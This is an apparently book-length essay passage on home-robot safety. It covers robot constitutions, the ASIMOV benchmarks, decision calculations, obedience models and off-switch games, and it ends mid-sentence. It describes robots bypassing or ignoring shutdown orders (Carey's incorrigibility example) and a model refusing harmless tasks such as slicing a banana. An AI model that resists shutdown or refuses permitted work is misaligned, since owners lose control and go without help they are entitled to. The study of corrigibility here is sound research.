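Stopping the robot is the usual safeguard, but stopping can also cause harm. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions directly into movement. Several would not start a prohibited task but completed it if they took over partway through. Others abandoned the task by dropping the bottle they were holding. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot that receives a new order while carrying a hot drink should first put the drink down safely.

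In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers Hansen and Xu (2026) report that Google DeepMind's robot-reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume when the area is clear. However, the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that its models' ability to stop when people approach "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot maker would therefore still need a conventional safety system underneath the model.

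### How Google DeepMind generated rules for robots

*Semantic safety* means avoiding harm that a robot can foresee only by understanding the objects and people involved. For example, a robot can cause harm without a collision by laying a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to a guest with an allergy. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to generate both the dangerous situations and the rules against them. The paper calls a list of such rules a *robot constitution*. Engineers place this plain-language list at the beginning of a model's instructions.

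The process started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices from videos recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, proposed a change that would make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules to prevent the bad ones. For a picture with an added chainsaw, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

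Sermanet and colleagues also used reports of 338,265 injuries treated in American emergency departments in 2023. Gemini turned these into scenes for test questions, such as a 68-year-old woman standing on the edge of a chair to reach a top shelf. The method can also turn injury reports into rules, but the robot constitutions in the published tests used only rules derived from images.

Thousands of separate rules contain many repetitions and some bad advice. A language model merged them by checking one rule at a time and keeping only those that added something new and raised no ethical problem. When the same group applied this method to rules drawn from science fiction, the model kept about 6% of the candidates (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025, *SciFi-Benchmark*).

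A language model then revised the rules. It invented a situation in which following a rule would lead to the wrong result, and amended the rule to deal with it. For instance, a ban on injuring people would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the model changed it to a duty to minimise harm. The process could repeat until the model found no more exceptions.

### What the alignment rates measure

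Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark from these scenes. A model must classify an instruction as undesirable or not, and its alignment rate is the share of its answers that match the judgement of human voters. Random guessing scores about 50%. In an adversarial version, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution. The table gives some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

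| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules from images, not amended | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

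Sermanet and colleagues give 84.3% as their best result, but this is an average of normal and adversarial conditions. In normal use, the same constitution scored 87.7%, four points more than using no constitution. Even that gain is uncertain, because the model without rules had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which the researchers concede is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a rule. They also compared 339 constitutions, so the best one's score is probably partly due to luck.

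The two lines about a good person did slightly better in normal use than a set of 128 rules as long as a short novel. Long constitutions mainly helped when someone had tampered with the model, because specific rules depend less on the model's corrupted sense of right and wrong. That protection is useful if strangers might try to hack a household's robot, but it adds little when the robot is working properly.

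Rules also made the model too cautious. In a live demonstration, it objected to cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items, and to cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call the latter a moral judgement on which people disagree. Refusing to slice a banana would only annoy the user, but a robot that read "respect people's privacy" just as literally could ignore a fall.

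### Later tests with video and a robot's own limits

A harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models can recognise danger as it develops. In one written scene, based on a hospital report, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and judge how much telling his grandmother would help. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 recognised the type of injury in 92.3% of written scenes on average. They were worse at judging the effect of an action, where the best score was 74%.

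Risks were even harder to recognise in short generated videos, where Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate than in text and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less. Gemini also estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, and its estimate was within half a second of the human raters' in 56% of the videos. An error of half a second could be enough for a robot to miss a falling child, but it would hardly matter for someone who had already been on the floor for ten minutes.

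In a third part of the test, models had to respect the physical limits of a specific robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kg. They pointed to at least one object that broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Further training on only 200 examples brought a Gemini robotics model's error rate below that of all the others. The models date from September 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But smaller models generally did worse, and a robot that has to react quickly without an internet connection may need a small one.

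*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests whether a model refuses tasks that break safety limits, triggers a protective stop when someone comes too close, keeps the robot from attempting tasks it can't do, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The announcement gives no scores and refers readers to a separate technical report. The benchmark is closer to the decisions a home robot faces than earlier versions were, but it mostly tests interventions that restrain the robot, which is a different skill from going into a bathroom to help someone.

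### When to open the bathroom door

The decision at the door depends on how likely the mother is to be hurt and what each outcome is worth to her. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she is hurt. Entering is worth 50 if she is and costs 2 if she is not, because it intrudes on her for nothing. Staying out is worth 0. All these numbers are invented. The expected value of entering at once is

0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.2,

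so entering is better than staying out. For any probability *p* that she is hurt, entering is worth 50*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 2/52, or about 4%. The robot should therefore act even though she is probably fine.

Knocking changes the calculation. If it costs 0.2 in time and annoyance and settles whether she is hurt, the robot enters only when she needs it:

0.1 × 50 − 0.2 = 4.8.

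This assumes that the delay does her no harm. If waiting reduces the value of the rescue from 50 to *R*, knocking first is worth 0.1*R* − 0.2, and entering at once is better only if *R* is below 34. A twenty-second delay would rarely reduce the value that much if she had a broken hip, but it might if she were breathing smoke or drowning. This fits the survey by Li and colleagues, in which support for direct entry was greater in a fire.

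People would disagree most about how much harm to assign to an intrusion. If the mother hates a camera seeing her undressed, entering for nothing might count as a harm of 10 instead of 2. The break-even chance then rises to about 17%, so the robot should not go straight in at 10%. Knocking is still worth 4.8, because a robot that knocks first does not enter when she is fine. It therefore needs to know much less about how she values her privacy.

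A knock will not always settle the question, because she may be unconscious or unable to hear it over the water. Suppose that when she is hurt, she stays silent 70% of the time, calls for help 25% of the time and wrongly says she is fine 5% of the time. When she is unhurt, she says so 80% of the time and doesn't hear the knock 20% of the time. Silence then raises the chance that she is hurt from 10% to 28%, and the robot should go in. If she says she is fine, the chance falls to 0.7%, and it should stay out. Even with these imperfect answers, knocking is worth about 4.2, more than entering at once.

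### False alarms

The robot also needs a way to estimate the 10%. A detector that listens for falls will miss some of them and mistake some dropped bottles for falls, and making it more sensitive usually means more false alarms. As with the robot's reports of the teenager's secrets, most of the alarms may be false.

Suppose the bathroom produces three harmless noises a day and two falls a year. A sensitive detector that catches 95% of falls and mistakes 2% of harmless noises for falls will raise about 24 alarms a year, 22 of them false. A stricter detector that catches only 80% of falls but mistakes just 0.5% of the noises will raise about seven, of which between five and six are false. These error rates are also invented. The table uses the values from the bathroom calculation and the same chances that someone answers a knock.

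| Detector | Falls caught | Harmless noises mistaken for falls | Yearly value of entering at every alarm | Yearly value of knocking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 2% | 51 | 77 |
| Strict | 80% | 0.5% | 69 | 72 |

The right fall detector depends on what the robot does after an alarm, so a maker that tunes the detector and the response separately could get both wrong. If the robot enters without knocking at every alarm, the family should choose the strict detector, even though it misses one fall in five. If the robot knocks first, the sensitive detector is better, because most false alarms end with the mother calling out that she is fine.

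The calculation gives the twentieth false alarm the same weight as the first. But the mother might start to ignore the knocks, so that her silence would no longer be a reliable sign that she needed help, or she might lock the door. Either way, the robot would become less useful the more often it interrupted. Makers could reduce interruptions by measuring error rates with the people who will use the robot, since someone who showers sitting on a stool makes different noises from someone who stands.

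### Failing to help and doing harm

The calculation gives a missed rescue the same weight as an equal harm the robot causes. Many people think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and the philosopher Philippa Foot devised cases to explore the difference. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, a doctor could kill one person and use the organs to save five. People tend to judge the two cases differently, although both trade one life for five. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that people do not generally agree on the right answers to such problems, so engineers cannot simply check a robot's choices against them.

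The bathroom is an easier case than the trolley. Foot's cases are hard largely because one person suffers for the benefit of others, whereas here the mother is both the person intruded on and the person rescued. The intrusion is also minor compared with a night on the floor. Someone who weighted harm the robot does five times as heavily as harm it allows would count the harm of entering as 10 instead of 2, which raises the break-even chance to 17%, but they would still want the robot to knock.

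Caution is better justified about what the robot does once it is inside. If she has broken her hip, lifting her could make the injury worse, and the ASIMOV-2.0 results give little confidence that the robot would judge its own limits correctly. Eide and Holt propose that a robot should give physical assistance only under live human supervision. They also argue that success in a care home does not show that a robot is ready for a private household. A robot that calls an ambulance, unlocks the front door and stays with her avoids most of this risk and still provides much of the help.

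A general duty to prevent harm would also have no obvious limit. A robot with such a duty might hide the chair the mother climbs on, follow her to the bath or forbid her to go out on icy days. She is entitled to take some risks with her own body, and a duty not to cause harm leaves her free to do so. This is a good argument against supervising everything she does, but it is much weaker after a thud and an unanswered knock, when she may be unable to choose anything.

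A failure to help is worse when the family relies on the robot. If the daughter stopped telephoning at noon because the robot was there, a robot that does nothing leaves her mother less safe than she was without one. People may also judge the robot harshly, since Komatsu and colleagues' participants blamed a robot more than a human for failing to intervene. But developers may not want people to rely on their models in this way. In the model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use it in healthcare or other safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure or kill someone. A maker that builds a home robot on such a model should tell the family that the robot does not replace a fall alarm.

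### Written rules against learned preferences

Written rules can cover dangers that nobody in the house has faced. With such a rule, the mother's robot can treat an unanswered knock after a thud as an emergency even if she has never fallen before. The family can read a rule, argue about it and change it. Engineers can test it systematically, for example by checking that a robot tries to evacuate the house in every simulated fire, day or night.

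Dennis and Fisher needed such a check because a rule that looked sensible had stopped the smart home they were developing from evacuating people during a fire at night. The system followed the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of the principle's conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People could not see their way out unless the lights were on, so the system ruled out evacuation because it required a slightly bad consequence as the means to a very good one.

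The designers understood the example and had set its values themselves, but they had not fully grasped what the condition implied. Dennis and Fisher conclude that it is not enough for the people affected to approve a system's rules. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, which would permit the evacuation. The same condition could keep a robot out of the bathroom. If the designers list "robot in the bathroom" as a bad consequence, the rule forbids it because it is the means by which the mother gets help. The rule allows it if they instead list her loss of privacy as a side effect of the robot's presence, a difference that a daughter reading the rule would be unlikely to notice.

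Rules also depend on what the robot perceives. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, as its rule requires, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. They cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that worked out its own safety boundaries from camera images. Its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

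Tsai and colleagues recommend that when a robot lacks the evidence to lift a restriction, it should keep the restriction in force while it checks again or asks. This works for their example of a folded cloth that may still have paint on it, because leaving the cloth unused does no harm. The same rule can fail at the bathroom door, where the restriction is the mother's order to stay out. If she is unconscious, the robot could keep asking and never get the answer that would let it in.

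Learned preferences are better suited to the details that differ from person to person. One woman would rather be seen on the floor by her daughter than by a robot, while another would prefer the robot. Such preferences determine how much she would mind the robot entering and whom it should fetch, and a constitution generated from pictures of other people's homes could not contain them. But people's behaviour on ordinary days reveals little about what they want in an emergency.

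The robot can therefore use the two methods for different parts of the decision. A written rule can require it to knock after a suspected fall and to get help if nobody answers, even if it has learned that the mother strongly prefers to be alone. It can then use what it has learned about her to decide how long to wait, whether to turn its cameras away as it enters, and whether to call her daughter or the neighbour first.

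## Obedience: when following the owner's order serves the owner

Most orders to a home robot involve no emergency. For example, an owner might tell the robot to wash a wool jumper at 60 degrees. The only question then is whether she is better off if the robot follows her order or does what it thinks she wants.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this question with one human and one robot. At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot carries out either that action or a different one. As in other assistance games, only the human knows the reward function. The robot can't ask questions, so it has to infer the function's weights from her orders, which are noisily rational.

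### Obedience and autonomy advantage

Let *h* be the history of situations and orders so far, *o* the latest order, π(*h*) the action the robot chooses, and *R* the reward to the owner. Milli and colleagues define two quantities:

obedience = P(π(*h*) = *o*)

autonomy advantage = E[*R*(π(*h*)) − *R*(*o*)]

Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order. Autonomy advantage is how much better off the owner is, on average, than if the robot had obeyed.

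In an invented example, washing a jumper on the right programme is worth 5 to the owner and on the wrong one 0, and she orders the right one 80% of the time. A robot that always obeys gets her 4 per wash on average, and has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. A robot that knew exactly what she wanted would get her 5 every time, so its autonomy advantage would be 1, but it would follow only 80% of her orders. A robot can't have both a positive advantage and an obedience of 1, because it can do better than an obedient robot only by departing from her orders.

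### Why obedience falls as the robot learns

Suppose the robot starts with no idea whether its owner wants her jumpers washed cool or hot. Since each order matches her preference 80% of the time, each one shifts the odds by a factor of four. After two orders for a cool wash, the odds are 16 to 1 that she prefers cool. If she then orders a hot wash, the odds drop to 4 to 1, still in favour of cool, so a robot that maximises her expected reward disobeys for the first time and washes the jumper cool. If she does prefer cool, the robot will eventually treat every order for a hot wash as a mistake, and in the long run it will obey 80% of her orders.

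Milli and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot's estimate converges to the owner's true weights, its obedience converges to the probability that her order is the best one, and its autonomy advantage rises to its maximum. With a more erratic owner, the advantage grows more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of her weights, but it eventually becomes larger because she makes more mistakes for the robot to correct.

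An owner who never errs leaves nothing to correct. The robot may still not know her weights, which Milli and colleagues call θ, but it can rule out every θ that would have made any of her orders second best. Under each θ that remains, her latest order *o* is at least as good as any other action *a*, so it is also at least as good on average:

E[*R*(*a*) | *h*] ≤ E[*R*(*o*) | *h*] for every action *a*

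In this model, the best robot obeys its owner even while it knows little about her. If she sometimes errs, it will eventually know enough to recognise some of the errors and do better by disobeying those orders. The best robot is fully obedient if and only if its owner is perfectly rational.

In practice, the owner may have ordered a hot wash because the cat had been sick on the jumper. The robot in the model can only obey or disobey, but a real one could point out that the owner usually washes jumpers cool and ask whether they want a hot wash this time.

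### Giving the first order the benefit of the doubt

A new robot has little information about its owner, so it should seldom overrule her. The best robot in the model may still do so, because it averages over all possible weights and its prior can outweigh her orders. In the bathroom calculation, a robot that initially assigned a 90% probability to the mother being "safety first" still assigned only 27% to "privacy first" after one order to stay out. The expected value would be 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 for staying out and 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 for coming in, so the robot would come in.

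A *maximum-likelihood* robot ignores the prior and adopts the weights under which the orders it has heard are most probable. A "privacy first" person is more likely to order it to stay out (88% against 27%), so this robot adopts the "privacy first" weights and obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that it obeys the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice, provided the engineers cap the size of the weights. No other robot that acts on an estimate of the owner's weights is more obedient to the first order.

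The maximum-likelihood robot also does not require an accurate estimate of β, the parameter for how erratic its owner is. A wrong β multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The robot that averages over possibilities performs best when its model is exactly right, but it is more fragile when the model is slightly wrong. A wrong β can lead it to the wrong action, because β determines how much the owner's orders count against its prior.

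In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the human ten possible actions at each step, described each action with ten features, and set β to 2. They drew the weights and features at random. A rough calculation suggests that, with these settings, the human orders the best action only about half the time. The maximum-likelihood robot earned more than a blindly obedient one. As it learned, its advantage rose towards the maximum possible and its obedience fell, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

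### A robot with no concept of modesty

These results assume that the robot's features cover everything the owner cares about. Suppose the robot is folding laundry in her bedroom when she wants to get dressed. She could give it one of three orders (the numbers are again invented).

| Order | Items folded by nine o'clock | Robot in the room while she dresses |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on folding | 10 | Yes |
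| Wait outside, then finish | 6 | No |
| Leave the laundry for today | 0 | No |

She tells it to wait outside. A robot with no concept of modesty considers only the middle column. If she likes folded laundry, carrying on is best, and if she dislikes it, leaving the laundry is best. No weight on folded laundry makes waiting outside the single best choice, so the robot takes her order for a mistake. Her order is most likely under a mildly positive weight, so even the maximum-likelihood robot stays in the room and keeps folding while she undresses. The order would make sense to the robot if it also had a feature for the right-hand column. If each folded item is worth 1 to her, waiting outside is best when she values the robot's absence at more than 4.

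In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been. Its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning a blindly obedient robot would have served the human better. A robot with surplus features was more obedient than one with the correct model, because it had more ways to explain an odd order. It still reached the maximum advantage eventually, since it learned to ignore the irrelevant features. Designers should therefore err towards too many features, though they can't add one for a concern they haven't thought of.

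A missing feature can also lead the robot to obey an order and learn the wrong lesson from it. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a woman pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. The robot has no feature for distance from people. It registers only the change in its distance from the table, so it learns to move closer to the table. Similarly, a robot told to leave the laundry so that its owner can dress may stop folding altogether.

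Tracking uncertainty does not prevent this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that such a robot compares its possible explanations with one another but does not check whether any of them is right. The paper proposes measuring how well the best explanation fits a correction and learning little from the correction if the fit is poor. It demonstrates this method on a robot arm with seven joints.

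Milli and colleagues propose a related test. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether a maximum-likelihood robot that had received only that order would have obeyed it. With a correct model, the maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always obey. If it would often have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the real robot remains obedient from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and equally well when none were. If the first ten orders were all about washing programmes, the test would not show whether the model was missing something that matters in the bedroom.

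### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the human's only order is to stop. The robot can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for her to stop it or let it go ahead.

Suppose papers cover the owner's desk shortly before a video call. Clearing the desk is worth 10 to her if she has finished with the papers and −12 if she is halfway through sorting them. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that she has finished. These numbers are invented too.

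| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Clears the desk without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 |
| Defers to an owner who never errs | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Defers to an owner who errs 20% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 12 = 3.84 |

Deferring is so valuable because the owner knows whether she has finished and the robot does not. If she never errs, she stops the robot exactly when clearing the desk would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

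If she errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth

6(1 − *e*) − 4.8*e* = 6 − 10.8*e*,

which is more than 1.2 as long as *e* is below about 44%. Someone who tossed a coin would err 50% of the time, so even rather poor judgement is worth consulting here.

The threshold is much lower for a confident robot. If the robot is 95% sure that the owner has finished with the papers, clearing the desk is worth 8.9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.1*e*. Deferring is therefore better only if her error rate *e* is below about 6%, so the robot would bypass an owner who errs one time in ten. As in the model of Milli and colleagues, a robot has less reason to obey as it learns more.

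A designer could try to preserve obedience by making the robot less certain about what its owner wants than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value for the human. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a general-purpose home robot would. Making the robot too certain is more dangerous. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people make mistakes, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want. The paper therefore warns against building robots on learning models that do not represent uncertainty.

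The calculation for the desk uses the same error rate whatever is at stake, but a noisily rational person errs less when the stakes are higher. With a β of 4, for instance, the owner would wrongly stop the robot about 8% of the time and wrongly let it go ahead about 5% of the time. Assuming that errors fall as stakes rise may be too generous to someone who is confused or very young, who may make their worst mistakes about the most important things.

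### Orders from a child or a person with dementia

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that the car should not let the toddler switch it off, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since it depends on the toddler's limited reasoning.

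The error rate in the formula applies to a kind of decision, not to a person, so a home robot need not disregard children or people with dementia. A woman with dementia may be wrong about whether she has taken her tablets but right that she is cold. The robot should bring a blanket when she orders it to, but check the pill box before bringing more tablets. It is worth consulting someone about her own desk even if she errs 30% of the time.

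The model also treats orders only as evidence, so if the robot knew she was wrong 90% of the time, its best policy would be to do the opposite of what she ordered. Nobody would accept that from a human carer. The model reaches this result because it gives no value to her having a say. Suppose having her decision respected is itself worth 3 to her. Deferring about the desk is then worth 9 − 10.8*e* and remains the better choice up to an error rate of about 72%. A designer who omits this value makes the same mistake as one who omits modesty, and again makes the robot too disobedient.

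Someone also has to estimate how often the person makes mistakes. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, a robot can't tell a person's mistakes from her preferences by observation alone. A diagnosis of dementia doesn't include an error rate either.

Orders to stop may be easier to handle than orders to do something. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove that a robot does its user no harm on average if three conditions hold. The robot must always stop when told to. The user must be *vigilant*, meaning she tells it to stop whenever letting it continue would be worse for her. The robot must also be *cautious*, meaning that stopping it would not leave her worse off than a neutral baseline.

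A toddler doesn't watch for danger, but how cautious a robot should be about obeying orders depends mostly on the robot. A car on a motorway can't safely stop whenever a passenger presses a button, while a robot folding towels can stop at any moment. During such chores, the robot can therefore obey "stop" from almost anyone and question only orders like "give me another tablet". In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the right response to a shutdown request also depends on the circumstances.

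### When the mistake is the robot's

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the case for deference assumes a correctly programmed robot. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to everyone, while a risky one is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In 10% of robots, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Because both are more than 1, it takes the risky action whatever the human orders and however much it learns about her. She loses 50 in 5% of all cases, and the resulting average loss of 2.5 is greater than the 2 she can gain at most in any case.

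Adding an order to shut down does not help, because the faulty robot expects to do more good by carrying on. It is uncertain about what its owner wants, but the possibilities it considers do not include the true value of −50.

If engineers instead hard-code the robot to stop when told, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. She then gets 1 from the 90% of robots that work and 0 from the rest, an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that plans ahead may avoid situations in which the command works. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. Offering exactly the reward the robot expected from carrying on works only if avoiding the off switch would reduce its reward at least slightly.

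Carey also found a gap in the test Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose the robot can't tell the difference between waiting outside with the bedroom door closed and waiting with it open, and records both as "wait outside". The owner always orders the door closed. The robot predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and then leaves the door open whenever it acts on its own judgement.

He concludes that a robot needs a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. This is a good argument for giving a home robot a stop button that does not depend on the model that interprets orders. But the button is a last resort, and few owners would want to shut the robot down every time they want privacy to dress.

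Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) includes a reply that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. It also illustrates the danger of misplaced certainty. If a robot is convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream and she asks for chocolate, it might conclude that she is reluctant to admit she likes something so plain.

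### Private information, repeated orders and too many questions

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has obtained code to delete files from a woman's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

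| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user's best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore does best by sometimes acting without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

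The assistant could tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues agree that if it can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer at no loss. But they prove that allowing one more possible message, or giving the human more information, can lead the assistant to defer less. A home robot can easily name a type of code, but it can't put everything its cameras capture into a sentence, so its owner will often have to decide with only part of the information.

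Bypassing the human raises her payoff in this game, but Garber and colleagues still worry about a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. They assume a single round, no penalty for asking questions and a human who never errs, and they do not know how common such situations are in practice.

Freedman and Gleave examined interactions that last many rounds. Suppose the robot proposes a bad plan, and the owner can only approve it or order a shutdown. If she orders a shutdown, the robot may expect to do more good by staying on and proposing another plan, so it ignores her. Giving her a third answer, "wait", solves this, because she then has no reason to order a shutdown unless she wants the robot off.

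People also judge long plans less reliably than short ones, which weakens the robot's reason to defer. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then it might ask before picking up a mug and again before rinsing a plate. Freedman and Gleave doubt that anyone would want such a robot, and prefer one that asks only when it is unsure. They add that, in their examples, robots that ignored a shutdown order typically paused or became cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the rejected plan. However, a robot with no concept of modesty would not be unsure at the moments when it should ask.

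Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons why an uncertain AI agent may not defer to people. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what they actually prefer.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks deference, access to the off switch, honesty and low impact strictly above the task reward, instead of relying on uncertainty to produce deference. No amount of useful work can therefore outweigh these values. He claims guarantees even when the human has only partial information. The 2025 version extends the guarantees to many steps and also bars the robot from gradually weakening human control. A robot that always deferred would give up most of its autonomy advantage. It would follow an order that ruined the jumper, but it would also leave the bedroom when told to.

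Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when an order serves their owner, but should err towards obedience while their models of people are unreliable. For a home robot today, that seems reasonable. The robot can question an odd order before obeying it, and a ruined jumper matters less than the owner being able to rely on being obeyed in her own bedroom.

### Whose reward counts

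The models of Milli and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include one robot and one human. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether AI agents still defer when several act together. A more serious omission for a home is that the models count only the owner's reward, so her mother, the guest and the neighbours matter only as far as she cares about them.

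In these models, a "perfectly rational" human is good at getting what she wants, whatever that is. Suppose the owner orders the robot to drill the floor at three in the morning and does not mind keeping her neighbour awake. The order fits her preferences, so the best robot in the model obeys it. It would also obey an order that put the neighbour in danger, if she did not mind that either. Learning her preferences more accurately would only make the robot more certain that it should obey.

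## Refusal: which orders a robot should decline and who may overrule it

Ranking people's safety above orders is one way to protect a neighbour whom the owner is willing to endanger. Isaac Asimov did this for the fictional robots in his 1942 short story "Runaround". His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two.

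### Why ranking safety first is not enough

When a teenager orders a robot to fetch a skateboard from the loft, whether Asimov's First Law lets it obey depends on what counts as harm. If a small chance of a broken wrist counts, the robot must refuse. It also can't let the teenager get the skateboard, so it would have to hide it, and probably the bicycle too. If harm counts only when it is certain to happen, the robot can fetch the skateboard, but it can also give a fourteen-year-old the car keys, because a crash isn't certain. And if a lonely afternoon indoors counts as harm, the robot may break the First Law whether it obeys or refuses.

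A robot cannot apply the ranking until somebody decides how likely and how serious a harm must be to count, and how far the robot must go to prevent harm it did not cause. The lower two laws, obedience and self-preservation, also conflict in Asimov's story "Runaround". An engineer on Mercury casually sends a robot to fetch selenium from a place that turns out to be full of caustic vapour. The robot is an expensive model with an unusually strong Third Law, which protects it from damage, and it circles the deposit, unable either to obey or to give up.

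In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues blame poor communication for this. The engineer called the errand routine, although his life depended on it. If the robot had refused and given its reason, he could have told it how urgent the job was or sent it to a safer deposit. A refusal can therefore help a robot find out what the speaker knows and wants, much as it can help people who work together.

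Another revision of the Second Law, cited by Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, requires a robot to respond to people "as appropriate for their roles" rather than simply obey them. This lets designers avoid thinking about an order's consequences, which Paster and colleagues consider a mistake. Roles can settle whether the teenager may give the robot orders, but not whether the skateboard is too dangerous.

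### One order, five tests

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. If the mother tells the robot to carry her armchair up to the spare room, where the guest is staying, the order could fail any of the five.

| Test | Question | How the armchair order could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do it? | It has never carried furniture upstairs |
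| Capacity | Is it physically able to? | The chair is heavier than its load limit |
| Priority and timing | Can it do it right now? | It is carrying hot soup to the table |
| Social role | Does its role oblige it to do this for this speaker? | The owner has reserved changes to the guest's room for herself |
| Permissibility | Would doing it violate a principle? | The teenager is sitting on the stairs, where the chair could fall |

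The mother needs to know which test her order failed. If the robot is busy, she can wait five minutes, and if the chair is too heavy, she can ask for the footstool instead. If her daughter, who owns the robot, has reserved the decision, the mother has to talk to her.

The test of social role covers what the speaker has the authority to order, as well as who is speaking. Briggs and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank, and a robot that tears the plank off the neighbour's fence. The contractor was entitled to ask for a plank but had no authority to let the robot take the neighbour's.

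Briggs and Scheutz programmed the last two tests as a logical rule:

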